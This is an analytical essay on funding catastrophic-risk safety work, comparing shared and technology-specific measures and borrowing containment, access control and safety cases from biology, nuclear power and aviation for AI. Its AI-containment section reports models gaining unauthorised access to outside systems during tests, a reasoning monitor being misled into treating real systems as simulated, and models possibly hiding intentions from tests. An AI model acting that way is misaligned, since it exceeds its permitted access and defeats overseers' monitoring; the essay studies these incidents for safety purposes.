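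Other writers accept that the risks have something in common but disagree about what follows. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, suggests that the complexity of modern societies can make them fragile enough to collapse. If so, watching for a dangerous inventor would miss much of the problem, and spare capacity in food and power supplies would be a better use of resources. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, wants governments to treat all human-made existential threats as a matter of security for humankind, and warns that treating them as a national security matter could make them worse. For example, a government that thought of AI mainly as a rival's weapon would have a reason to develop it faster.

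A foundation with $100 million a year cannot establish a world government, but Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely. Nearly all his examples are from biology. They include tracking laboratory equipment, checking the backgrounds of staff, monitoring outbreaks and improving air filters. A funder who accepted his very general argument could therefore begin with technology-specific work.

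### The case for specialising

Catastrophes from different technologies may have almost nothing in common. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) classifies extinction risks by how they start, how they grow to a global scale and how they reach everyone. In one of its examples, terrorists release an engineered virus. The damage grows in many small steps as people infect one another, and the virus reaches everyone because people carry it with them. In another, an AI system improves itself in a way its makers did not foresee. The damage grows in one or a few large jumps, and the system reaches everyone because it deliberately kills people who might interfere with its goals. The two examples fall into different categories at every stage, so there is no particular reason to expect a measure that interrupts one to interrupt the other.

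Useful safety work also tends to need deep knowledge of a field. The scientists who warned about mirror life knew how immune systems recognise bacteria and what limits microbial populations. A generalist would probably not have seen the danger, and could not have judged whether a proposed defence would work. Specialists also missed the danger for years, which is a reason to give them time and money to look for hazards in their own fields.

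General measures may also be too weak to stop any particular catastrophe. Excellent emergency plans would help a government manage an epidemic, but it couldn't end the epidemic without a vaccine. But weak measures can add up. A funder who bought ten independent measures, each of which reduced every risk by 2%, would reduce each risk by about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The case for specialising is strongest where a known technology-specific measure can block the main route to disaster.

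### Where protection overlaps most

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide protection into three layers. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to begin. Response stops it from growing into a global catastrophe. Resilience, in their narrow sense, stops a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. If *c* is the chance that a danger gets past prevention, *g* the chance that it then gets past response, and *e* the chance that it finally gets past resilience, the probability of extinction is

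*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*.

Suppose prevention has a 10% chance of failing, response 20% and resilience 5%. The risk of extinction is then 0.1%, and halving any one of the three chances would halve it. Cutting one of them by a percentage point, however, would lower the total by a tenth for prevention, a twentieth for response and a fifth for resilience. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which layer's failure rate people can halve most often with the money available. A large asteroid, for example, does global damage almost from the start, which makes response nearly useless, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food. For most risks, they expect each layer to have some cheap opportunities and recommend that anyone with a large budget fund all three.

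Safety work for different technologies overlaps least in the technical part of prevention. AI alignment research, for example, does nothing to keep a virus in a laboratory. There is more overlap in the rules and habits of the institutions involved, such as checking for hazards before an experiment.

Emergency response is only partly shared across technologies. A test for a virus cannot detect a rogue AI system, but governments can use the same chain of command and backup communications in both emergencies. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also advise making sure that the plan for any emergency will survive it. For example, a plan for a power cut should not exist only on a computer.

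The overlap is greatest in resilience, because survivors need food, shelter and technical knowledge whatever caused the disaster. But resilience is weakest against one of the scenarios that most worry AI researchers: an AI system trying to kill everyone could anticipate the survivors' plans and look for their shelters.

How much resilience is worth also depends on what a funder is trying to prevent. A refuge that saved a few thousand people after everyone else had died would prevent extinction but hardly change the death toll, so it could matter a great deal to a foundation concerned with the far future and very little to a health ministry. The two could agree more easily on food reserves, because these could also prevent deaths in a smaller disaster.

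Shared work can also protect the layers themselves. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two airliners collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted extra flights to this one, and the congestion kept planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Similarly, a regional war might disable safeguards against a pandemic by making governments less willing to cooperate. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether the next dollar does most good against a specific risk, a group of risks or underlying weaknesses like these.

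### What the main shared measures would do

| Measure | Dangerous AI system | Engineered pathogen | Unknown technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Monitoring could reveal bad behaviour, but perhaps too late to stop a fast escalation | Tests of patients and sewage could find an outbreak while it was small | Horizon scans might spot it, but nobody could build a detector for it |
| Liability and insurance | Would give developers a reason to test more | Would make risky laboratory work more expensive, but would not deter terrorists | Insurers would have no basis for a price |
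| Confidential reporting | Staff could report skipped safety tests | Technicians could report leaks or suspicious orders | Scientists could report a danger that no rule mentions |
| Food reserves | Useful if an attack cut off power and transport | Would feed people during a shutdown | Useful if the harm disrupted farming or trade |
| Refuges | Little use against a system that searched for them | Good for people sealed in before exposure | Depends on how the harm spreads |

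In an early-warning system, a single team can look for future risks across many technologies, but the instruments that detect actual harm are harder to share because most are specific to one technology. Their value also depends on how early they detect it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that an early response matters most when damage grows exponentially, as in an epidemic. If cases doubled every three days, a warning nine days earlier would come when the outbreak was one-eighth the size.

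The Future of Humanity Institute proposed compulsory insurance for institutes doing potentially dangerous research, which would make them pay for some of the risk they impose on others. Suppose a laboratory has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that costs about $16 trillion, as Covid-19 cost the United States. A fair premium would be $160 million a year, which would persuade most institutes to do something safer. But no insurer could pay a claim of $16 trillion, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no court to order payment. Insurance is therefore better suited to accidents that are serious but survivable, though it would still help with larger ones if the same precautions prevented both.

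Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that liability can also backfire, because people who expect blame may conceal a danger. To offset some of this, scientists and engineers could report concerns anonymously to a government contact point, as the Future of Humanity Institute suggested. It would resemble an anti-terrorism hotline but would also cover accidents and side effects. This is probably the best shared measure against an unknown technology, because people could report a danger that fits no existing category. But it would need staff who understood both virology and machine learning, so even a shared hotline depends on specialists.

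Governments can prepare food reserves and refuges without predicting what will go wrong. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute told Open Philanthropy that such preparations would be easier to sell politically if they also helped in common disasters such as hurricanes and droughts. The public would then get some benefit even if the catastrophe never came. The case for refuges is less clear. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite a proposal for permanently occupied underground shelters, which would help if a virus spread widely before anyone noticed it. They also cite Nick Beckstead's argument that new refuges would add little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some of that protection.

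Even resilience depends partly on the hazard. *No Place to Hide* compares how well places would withstand seven hazards, including nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, cyberattacks and pandemics, and finds none resilient to all of them. Australia does well against the widest range, but it would still need international trade. Isolation, food self-sufficiency, good government and decentralised systems help most often, but many of these conflict with one another.

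Mirror life is a fair test of how well such measures protect against unforeseen dangers, because the 2014 brief missed it. Shared work would have been more useful for discovering this danger than for surviving it. A hotline for scientists might have led to an earlier warning. Food reserves would have helped for a while, but a mirror bacterium that infected crops could outlast them, and a refuge would have had to keep its air clean indefinitely.

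### When shared work is worth more

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two measures that cost the same. The shared measure reduces the risk from each of technologies A, B and C by 2% of its present level. The specific measure reduces one of the risks by 5% and leaves the others unchanged.

| Choice | Risk removed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Shared measure | 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.15 |
| Specific measure for A (5% risk) | 0.25 |
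| Specific measure for B (2% risk) | 0.10 |
| Specific measure for C (0.5% risk) | 0.025 |
| Specific measure for one picked at random | 0.125 on average |

The specific measure is best if the funder knows that A is the most dangerous technology, but the shared measure is better if the funder has no idea which one is.

In general, let a shared measure reduce each risk *R* by a fraction *s*, which may differ between technologies, and let a specific measure reduce the risk from technology *j* by a fraction *t*. At equal cost, the shared measure is better if

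*s*₁*R*₁ + *s*₂*R*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*R*ₙ > *tR*ⱼ.

If *s* is the same for every technology, the shared measure is better whenever technology *j* accounts for less than *s*/*t* of the total risk. In the example, *s*/*t* is 0.4. A accounts for 67% of the total, B for 27% and C for 7%, so only A justifies specific work. If the target is picked at random from *n* technologies, the shared measure is better on average when *t*/*s* is less than *n*. A specific measure therefore has to be stronger to justify choosing it when there are more equally plausible dangers.

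Shared work is therefore better for a funder who doesn't know which technology is most dangerous, but a funder doesn't need to be very well informed to do better with specific work. Suppose the funder picks A with probability *q* and otherwise picks B or C at random. The specific measure then removes 0.25*q* + 0.0625(1 − *q*) percentage points of risk on average, which exceeds the shared measure's 0.15 once *q* is above 47%. Choosing among all three at random would give a *q* of 33%. Research on which technology is most dangerous is also valuable. For a funder who starts out ignorant, a study that reliably identified A would raise the risk removed from 0.15 to 0.25 points, a gain two-thirds as large as the shared measure's.

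Much depends on whether the shared measure works against every technology. If it had no effect on A, it would remove only 0.05 points of risk, less than a specific measure aimed at a technology chosen at random. Unlisted technologies strengthen the case for the shared measure, since it might help with them and the specific one would not. But in this example, their combined risk would have to be 5%, as high as A's, for the shared measure to match specific work on A.

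How much more effective a technology-specific measure must be to beat a shared one depends on that technology's share of the total risk, not on the size of the total, so people who disagree about how large the risks are may still agree about what to fund. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts' estimate of extinction risk from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. But if AI and engineered pathogens are the only two risks considered, AI accounts for 75% of the total on the experts' figures and 97% on the superforecasters'. On either set of figures, an AI-specific measure would be better than a shared measure of the same cost if it cut AI risk by over a third more, in relative terms, than the shared measure cut both risks. The forecasts don't show whether such a measure exists.

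## Testing whether safety methods carry over from one field to another

The case for shared work depends on how much one measure reduces the risk from several technologies, which is hard to check. AI developers have produced some evidence by borrowing safety methods from biology, nuclear power and aviation. Parts of these methods worked for AI, but others failed because an AI system is a different kind of hazard.

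### Graded containment

Microbiologists sort pathogens into four risk groups, from microbes that do not make healthy adults ill to those that cause serious or lethal diseases for which there is usually no treatment. They also sort laboratories into four biosafety levels. At level 1, staff follow ordinary hygiene, such as washing their hands. A level 3 laboratory has double doors and filtered air, and fans keep its pressure below that of the surrounding rooms so that air leaks in rather than out. At level 4, staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves in a sealed cabinet. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) traces the concern behind this system to a survey of about 5,000 laboratories around 1950, which found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths.

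In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic adopted "AI Safety Levels" modelled on these, which required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. According to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

At first, "AI Safety Level" could mean either a model or the safeguards around it. In 2024 Anthropic separated the two, much as biologists separate a microbe's risk group from a laboratory's biosafety level. Access was a harder problem, because a level 4 laboratory protects people by keeping them away from the virus, while an AI company makes money by letting people use its model. Anthropic therefore needed safeguards against both misuse by customers and theft of the model.

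The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. It keeps the levels only as names for safeguards already in use. For more capable future models, Anthropic now considers a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and wants developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low.

The World Health Organization had made a similar change in biology. The risk of working with a microbe depends on the procedure and the staff's competence as well as the microbe's risk group. For example, growing large amounts of a bacterium is more dangerous than testing a sample in which the bacteria are dead. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) explains that the old scheme had led people to think the risk group directly determined the level of laboratory needed. WHO now asks laboratories to assess each kind of work and add stronger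 controls where the core requirements are not enough.

Both fields moved away from rigid levels, which suggests that the levels were a useful starting point but a poor final rule. However, WHO kept minimum requirements for every laboratory, while Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic now commits to delaying its most capable models only if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of competitors, or strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures, though it remains free to pause in other cases. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Laboratory safety has no real equivalent of this problem, because a laboratory director gains nothing by relaxing the precautions for Ebola when a rival does.

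Records of laboratory accidents are incomplete. In *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) found published reports of 309 infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes. Procedural errors caused 69% of the infections. Only three of the 309 involved a pathogen from the highest risk group, but this is weak evidence that level 4 containment works, because far fewer people handle those pathogens. In *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025) counted 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. The total is probably larger more because the search was wider than because safety declined. Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*.

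Expensive containment can also fail because of a cheap component. In 2007 a damaged wastewater pipe at a high-containment site in Britain led to an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. In 2019 expired disinfectant let *Brucella* bacteria escape in Lanzhou, China, and health officials had counted 10,528 cases by the end of November 2020.

### What happened when AI containment failed

The AI incidents of 2026 began with a similar mistake. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

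The models' next actions have no parallel in a laboratory accident. A virus that gets into a broken pipe goes wherever the water carries it. It may evolve, but it does not search for a way out. The models worked on each test for roughly 10 to 34 hours, trying different ways to complete the task. A model that works this way can find an opening that a passive hazard would miss. Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt to conceal their actions and no goal beyond the assigned task, so it would be wrong to describe them as plotting an escape.

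An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a containment system has 1,000 possible routes out, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being open by mistake. A passive hazard that happens to meet ten of them has a chance of getting out of

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%.

A system that tries all 1,000 has a chance of

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The walls are equally good in both cases. A laboratory also gives a pathogen many chances to escape, one for each risky procedure, but the pathogen cannot choose among them or learn from a failed attempt.

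Unlike an air filter, a monitor can also be misled by what it checks. One type that Anthropic tested reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Other safeguards did better in the same tests. The filters on one of Anthropic's released models would have blocked all three incidents that the company studied in depth. The models in the incidents were running without such filters, as is standard in cybersecurity tests.

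Isolation alone would not have been enough either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions. Using several barriers and investigating every accident are therefore practices that carry over well from biology. But planners cannot assume that a barrier's measured strength will also carry over, because it may depend on what the barrier has to contain.

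### Scientists' self-restraint

In July 1974, a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly biologists but also some lawyers and physicians, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume.

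They matched each type of experiment to a level of containment, and added a biological barrier by recommending weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory. They continued to defer the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health used this approach in binding guidelines for the researchers it funded. The agency relaxed the guidelines over the following years as the feared harms did not appear.

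The experiments may have been safer than people feared, so the meeting does not deserve all the credit for the absence of a disaster. The meeting largely set aside deliberate misuse. Its clearest success is that scientists paused the experiments before anyone had been hurt and resumed them under rules that a funder could enforce.

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, whose earlier AI conference influenced Open Philanthropy, brought AI researchers and others to Asilomar. They produced 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90% of the participants supported. One principle was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another was that AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could lead to rapid growth should be subject to strict safety and control measures.

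The organisers borrowed the location and the idea that a field should set its own norms, but not the parts that had made the 1975 agreement practical. Nobody paused any work, the principles did not match particular experiments to precautions, and no funder made them binding. A comparable agreement would have been much harder to reach in AI, because by 2017 private companies were paying for much of the leading research and competing over the results. In 1975 most of the relevant scientists depended on public grants, and their experiments had little immediate commercial value.

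The principle on self-improvement has since become relevant. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. One way to meet it is for AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would have without much help from AI, provided that automation is plausibly the main cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones.

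The 2017 principle does not specify what "strict" control would require at that point. Anthropic's policy is more specific. For instance, the company plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. But it treats the most demanding precautions as recommendations for the whole industry and does not commit to following them on its own.

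Later that month, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November to January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company was moving dozens of employees from model development to cybersecurity, monitoring and other safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a precaution and said it might last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress. Restraint by a single company is useful, especially if it uses the time to fix known weaknesses. But the 1974 request went to every laboratory in the field, so a laboratory could comply without watching a rival continue. A similar pause in AI would require an agreement among competitors and some way to check that they were keeping to it.

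### Control of access

Screening DNA orders works because most biologists buy their DNA from suppliers, who can refuse to sell it. A specialist has to examine any match the software finds, because harmless organisms share many genes with harmful ones. Suppliers check the customer as well as the sequence, because a vaccine laboratory may have good reasons to buy something an unknown buyer should not have.

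AI companies have copied both checks. In 2024 Anthropic described plans for software that would check users' requests, and the model's answers as they were generated. The company also planned to vet organisations that needed weaker restrictions on how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their work was. Its current policy still combines filters for the general public with exemptions for trusted users.

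Speed and volume forced a change in the method. A DNA supplier can hold a suspicious order for days while its staff make enquiries, but an AI company usually has to decide within seconds. If it received 100 million requests a day and its software wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would have 100,000 false alarms a day, far too many for staff to investigate individually. Anthropic therefore planned to have AI models examine suspicious conversations more closely, and to respond quickly when someone found a way around the filters.

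A request in ordinary language is also harder to judge than a DNA sequence. The same chemistry question might come from a student or a poisoner, and if the model refuses to answer, the user can easily rephrase the question many times. Anthropic expects its safeguards to continue to keep catastrophic misuse from becoming more likely, but says it cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

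DNA screening has serious gaps. In 2023, with the FBI's knowledge, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to buy disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the fragments. This showed that an attacker might not need to search long to find a careless supplier. It did not show that anyone could easily make the virus, since the sales were legal and the fragments were harmless by themselves.

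Both fields also have products that let users bypass the supplier. A laboratory with its own DNA synthesiser can make short sequences without placing an order, and anyone who downloads an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it without the developer's filters. Manufacturers can build screening software into a synthesiser, but users can often remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. Access control therefore carries over best to AI systems that developers keep on their own servers.

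Companies in different fields could share some of this work. A DNA supplier and an AI company may both need to know whether a person really works at a vaccine laboratory. A trusted service could check this for both, though each company would still need its own specialists to decide what a verified researcher may have.

### Safety arguments and outside inspection

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In Britain, the operator of a nuclear plant has to produce one. The operator might claim that the reactor will shut down in an emergency, and support this with narrower claims about the control rods, the backup system and the staff. Each narrower claim is based on evidence such as tests or operating records, so a critic can identify the weakest step.

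Aircraft designers use similar reasoning and can often attach numbers to it. Regulators generally expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to be no more likely than about one in a billion per flight hour. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours:

1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000,000.

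The calculation collapses if one fault can disable both systems.

A safety case can follow a good format and still make a bad argument. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and missed serious hazards. Outside inspection is meant to catch such complacency. The American nuclear regulator stations its own inspectors at power plants and can order a plant to shut down. The American aviation regulator, by contrast, delegated much of the checking of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

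AI companies adopted versions of both methods in 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misaligned models on eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. The report supports this latter claim with experience of earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, and direct tests of the models' behaviour.

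The structure carries over well, but the evidence is much weaker than in aviation. Engineers can measure how long a pump runs before it breaks, but nobody has a comparable failure rate for an AI model's goals. The supporting claims may also fail together. A model good at hiding its intentions could pass the behavioural tests, and the same ability might have misled researchers about earlier models. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

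The 2026 incidents confirmed that testing has gaps, since Anthropic's checks before release had not shown that its models could misbehave so seriously. When the company later recreated part of the worst incident in a simulation, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. This suggests an improvement, but Anthropic is unsure how well such simulations predict what a model would do in the real world.

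Outside inspectors have already made some difference. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of the August report using a private version and other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

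The disagreement was narrow. According to Zinner, Anthropic had reported that AI progress was speeding up by less than a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private report. Hardly anyone could measure AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. The review was still valuable because it showed the public how close Anthropic was to the threshold. METR thought the public report had understated this closeness.

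These reviewers have much less power than a nuclear inspector. Anthropic invited METR to review it and could redact non-public information from the review, though METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected its findings. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them, saying the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Anthropic has also committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, which brings them closer to the work, as resident inspectors are at a nuclear plant, but does not give them a regulator's authority to stop it.

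Biologists could also borrow more from nuclear inspection. Garbuglia and colleagues report that no comprehensive international register of high-containment laboratories exists, and published counts of level 4 laboratories range from 43 to 110. They suggest that an independent international body audit such laboratories. Nuclear inspection methods look easier to apply to these laboratories than to AI, because auditors could physically check air filters and training records.

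### A practical test for borrowing a method

Before paying to move a safety method from one field to another, a funder can compare the two hazards on five points. The table does this for three hazards discussed above and for mirror bacteria.

| | Laboratory pathogen | Nuclear reactor | Advanced AI system | Mirror bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How harm starts | Accident, theft or deliberate release | Equipment failure, human error or sabotage | Misuse, unintended goals or failed isolation | Accident or deliberate release |
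| How it spreads | Between hosts, over days or weeks | Fallout from one site | Through computer networks, possibly within seconds | By copying itself in the environment or in hosts |
| Whether the hazard adapts | By evolution | No | Yes, even during a single task | By evolution |
| How many actors can cause it | Thousands of laboratories | A few hundred plants | A few leading developers, but millions of users | Nobody yet |
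| Whether people can measure it beforehand | Often, from experiments and past outbreaks | Mostly, by testing components | Partly, but a model may recognise a test | Hardly, without making one |

Each method depends on some of these points more than others. Containment with fixed levels works only if people can measure the hazard beforehand and the hazard does not actively look for gaps. A voluntary pause depends much more on how many actors have to agree. Access control requires a supplier that users cannot easily avoid. A safety case can handle an unfamiliar hazard, but its conclusion is only as strong as the evidence people can gather before something goes wrong.

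For mirror bacteria, the test favours voluntary restraint, like the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, over reliance on high-containment laboratories. Few laboratories would have to hold back, they would give up little, and a single escape could be irreversible.

A trial should still follow the comparison. A funder could pay an independent team to try to defeat the borrowed method under realistic conditions, as the MIT researchers did with DNA screening. The funder should then use the measured effect in the calculation for shared work, rather than assume the method works equally well everywhere.

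In the earlier example with technologies A, B and C, the shared measure cut each risk by 2% and removed 0.15 percentage points in total. A specific measure aimed at a technology chosen at random removed 0.125 points on average. If the shared measure keeps its full effect on B and C, it removes 0.05 points from their combined risk, so it must remove at least 0.075 points from A's 5% risk to do as well as the specific measure. That is a 1.5% cut in A's risk, three quarters of the effect the example assumed. If the shared measure lost half its effect when applied to A, it would remove 0.10 points in total, and even a funder who had no idea which technology was most dangerous would do better on average with specific work.

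## Deciding which technologies to speed up or slow down

Funders can also try to change when technologies arrive. An engineered virus would do much less damage if clean indoor air and fast diagnosis were already in place than if they came afterwards. Influencing the order of arrival is called differential technology development. A planner who uses it has to consider all the technologies together, because the value of speeding one up depends on how it changes the risk from the others.

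Bostrom proposed choosing which technologies to speed up or slow down in 2002, two years after Joy's call to give up the most dangerous research. He thought a fully effective ban on a technology with large commercial potential was probably impossible, especially if the technology needed no rare materials or large factories. Imperfect rules may be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because a few violations do little harm, but a single violation could be fatal with self-copying machines. People still have some control over how fast technologies develop and which come first. In biology, Bostrom wanted to hold back weapons and promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors. He considered a development neutral for security if it helped attack and defence equally.

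Twenty years later, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into advice for governments and funders. The first version proposed it as a principle of responsible innovation. The December 2023 revision presents it as one consideration among several, which helps officials think of options that they should then judge on broader grounds. This change is sensible, because a strict principle could require a government to delay a technology that cures malaria if it also slightly raises one risk.

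### Three kinds of protective technology

Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce the risk from another. A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology so that it does less harm. A defensive technology leaves the dangerous one as it is but protects people from it. A substitute provides similar benefits with less risk. The biological examples below come from *Differential Technology Development*, a later chapter by Sandberg, one of Sandbrink's co-authors.

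| | Biology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Engineered microbes with a different genetic code, which cannot swap genes with wild ones | Alignment training, which modifies the AI system itself |
| Defensive | A vaccine against a whole class of viruses | Software that finds and repairs flaws before AI-assisted intruders exploit them |
| Substitute | An animal vaccine without a live virus, in place of one that spreads from animal to animal | A specialised model that designs drugs, in place of a general agent that can also act on its own |

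Safety technologies work only if the people who run the dangerous technology adopt them. In the 1960s, American engineers developed electronic locks to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sandberg recounts that the armed forces resented the locks and took years to install them properly, and that officers may have set the codes to a row of zeros. A terrorist would leave a safety feature out. Defensive technologies don't depend on the attacker's cooperation, which is a strong reason to prefer them for protecting against misuse. Substitutes for a dangerous technology have to be good enough that people choose them.

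### Foreseeing effects and changing the timing

The approach works only if planners can foresee roughly what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible.

People have a poor record of predicting how technologies will be used. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers later used a translation of his book to help design a stealth bomber. Since Cold War censors missed this military use, a foundation's staff will also fail to foresee some uses of new technologies.

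Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature. Physicists could tell that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than a conventional one before anyone had built it, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps, or spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. General-purpose technologies are the hardest to predict, because they have so many uses. The objection that forecasts are poor is therefore a strong one against a plan to "speed up biotechnology" or "slow down AI", but a much weaker one against a plan to speed up air filters.

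People have had mixed success in slowing technologies down. Sandberg reviewed past bans and concludes that they can work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority makes the decision, though none of the bans he reviewed was completely effective. In 1995 governments agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in battle, and armies have shown little interest in them since. American export controls on encryption in the same decade largely failed because people could copy the code anywhere. Engineered viruses are similarly hard to control because a small laboratory is easy to hide. Advanced AI is a mixed case because it requires enormous data centres, but many companies and governments badly want it.

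The best evidence that people can speed a technology up comes from low-emission energy. The price of a solar panel has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped. After ten doublings, a panel would cost

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

of its original price. Early doublings are also the cheapest to pay for, because they involve few panels, so public support at that stage can bring forward everything that follows. Solar power shows that persistent support can bring forward a cleaner substitute. It is a favourable example, though. Governments supported it for decades, and once it was cheap it had an enormous ordinary market. A stockpile of respirators has no such market. The Manhattan and Apollo projects probably saved a decade or more each, but they took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

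Speeding up a protective technology also needs less agreement than slowing down a dangerous one. Suppose ten laboratories could each develop something harmful, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Now suppose ten funders consider a useful defence, and each has a 20% chance of recognising its value. The chance that at least one pays for it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Sandberg uses this asymmetry to argue for concentrating on acceleration. The argument is a good answer to the objection that slowing technologies requires cooperation, provided the funders are right about which projects are protective.

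### A biological case

Suppose the threat is an engineered airborne virus with no vaccine. Without precautions, each infected person infects three others.

Three defences would help even if nobody knew which virus to expect. Filters or ultraviolet lamps can disinfect indoor air. Reusable respirators can protect hospital staff and the workers who keep food and power supplies going. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic sequences in sewage or patient samples, instead of testing for known diseases one by one.

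If disinfection cut transmission by 40% and respirators cut it by half, and the two effects were independent, each case would lead to

3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9

new cases, and the outbreak would shrink. Neither measure would be enough alone, since disinfection would leave 1.8 new cases and respirators 1.5. The percentages are invented, and the real ones would depend on where people caught the virus. Lamps in offices would do little about infections at home.

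Sequencing gives the other measures more time to work. If a laboratory must see a fixed number of viral fragments before it raises the alarm, reading ten times as much genetic material lets it detect a virus when a tenth as many people have it. If infections double every three days, the alarm comes about ten days earlier. Gaining another ten days would require another tenfold increase in sequencing, so the price of sequencing matters a great deal.

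Each defence has a different obstacle, so money should speed them up in different ways:

- Air disinfection needs trials in real buildings, long-term safety tests of the lamps, and building standards that give landlords a reason to install it.
- Respirators already exist. Manufacturers need advance orders that keep their factories open between epidemics.
- Sequencing needs long-term contracts with sewage plants and hospitals, and software that can tell a dangerous new sequence from the many harmless unknown ones.

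Defences against a dangerous engineered virus arrive in time if people install them before many groups can make the virus. Suppose forecasters expect many groups to gain this ability between 5 and 15 years from now, with every date equally likely. Defences installed in year 9 have a 60% chance of coming first. Installing them two years earlier raises the chance to 80%. Delaying the dangerous ability by two years has the same effect, because only the gap between the two dates matters.

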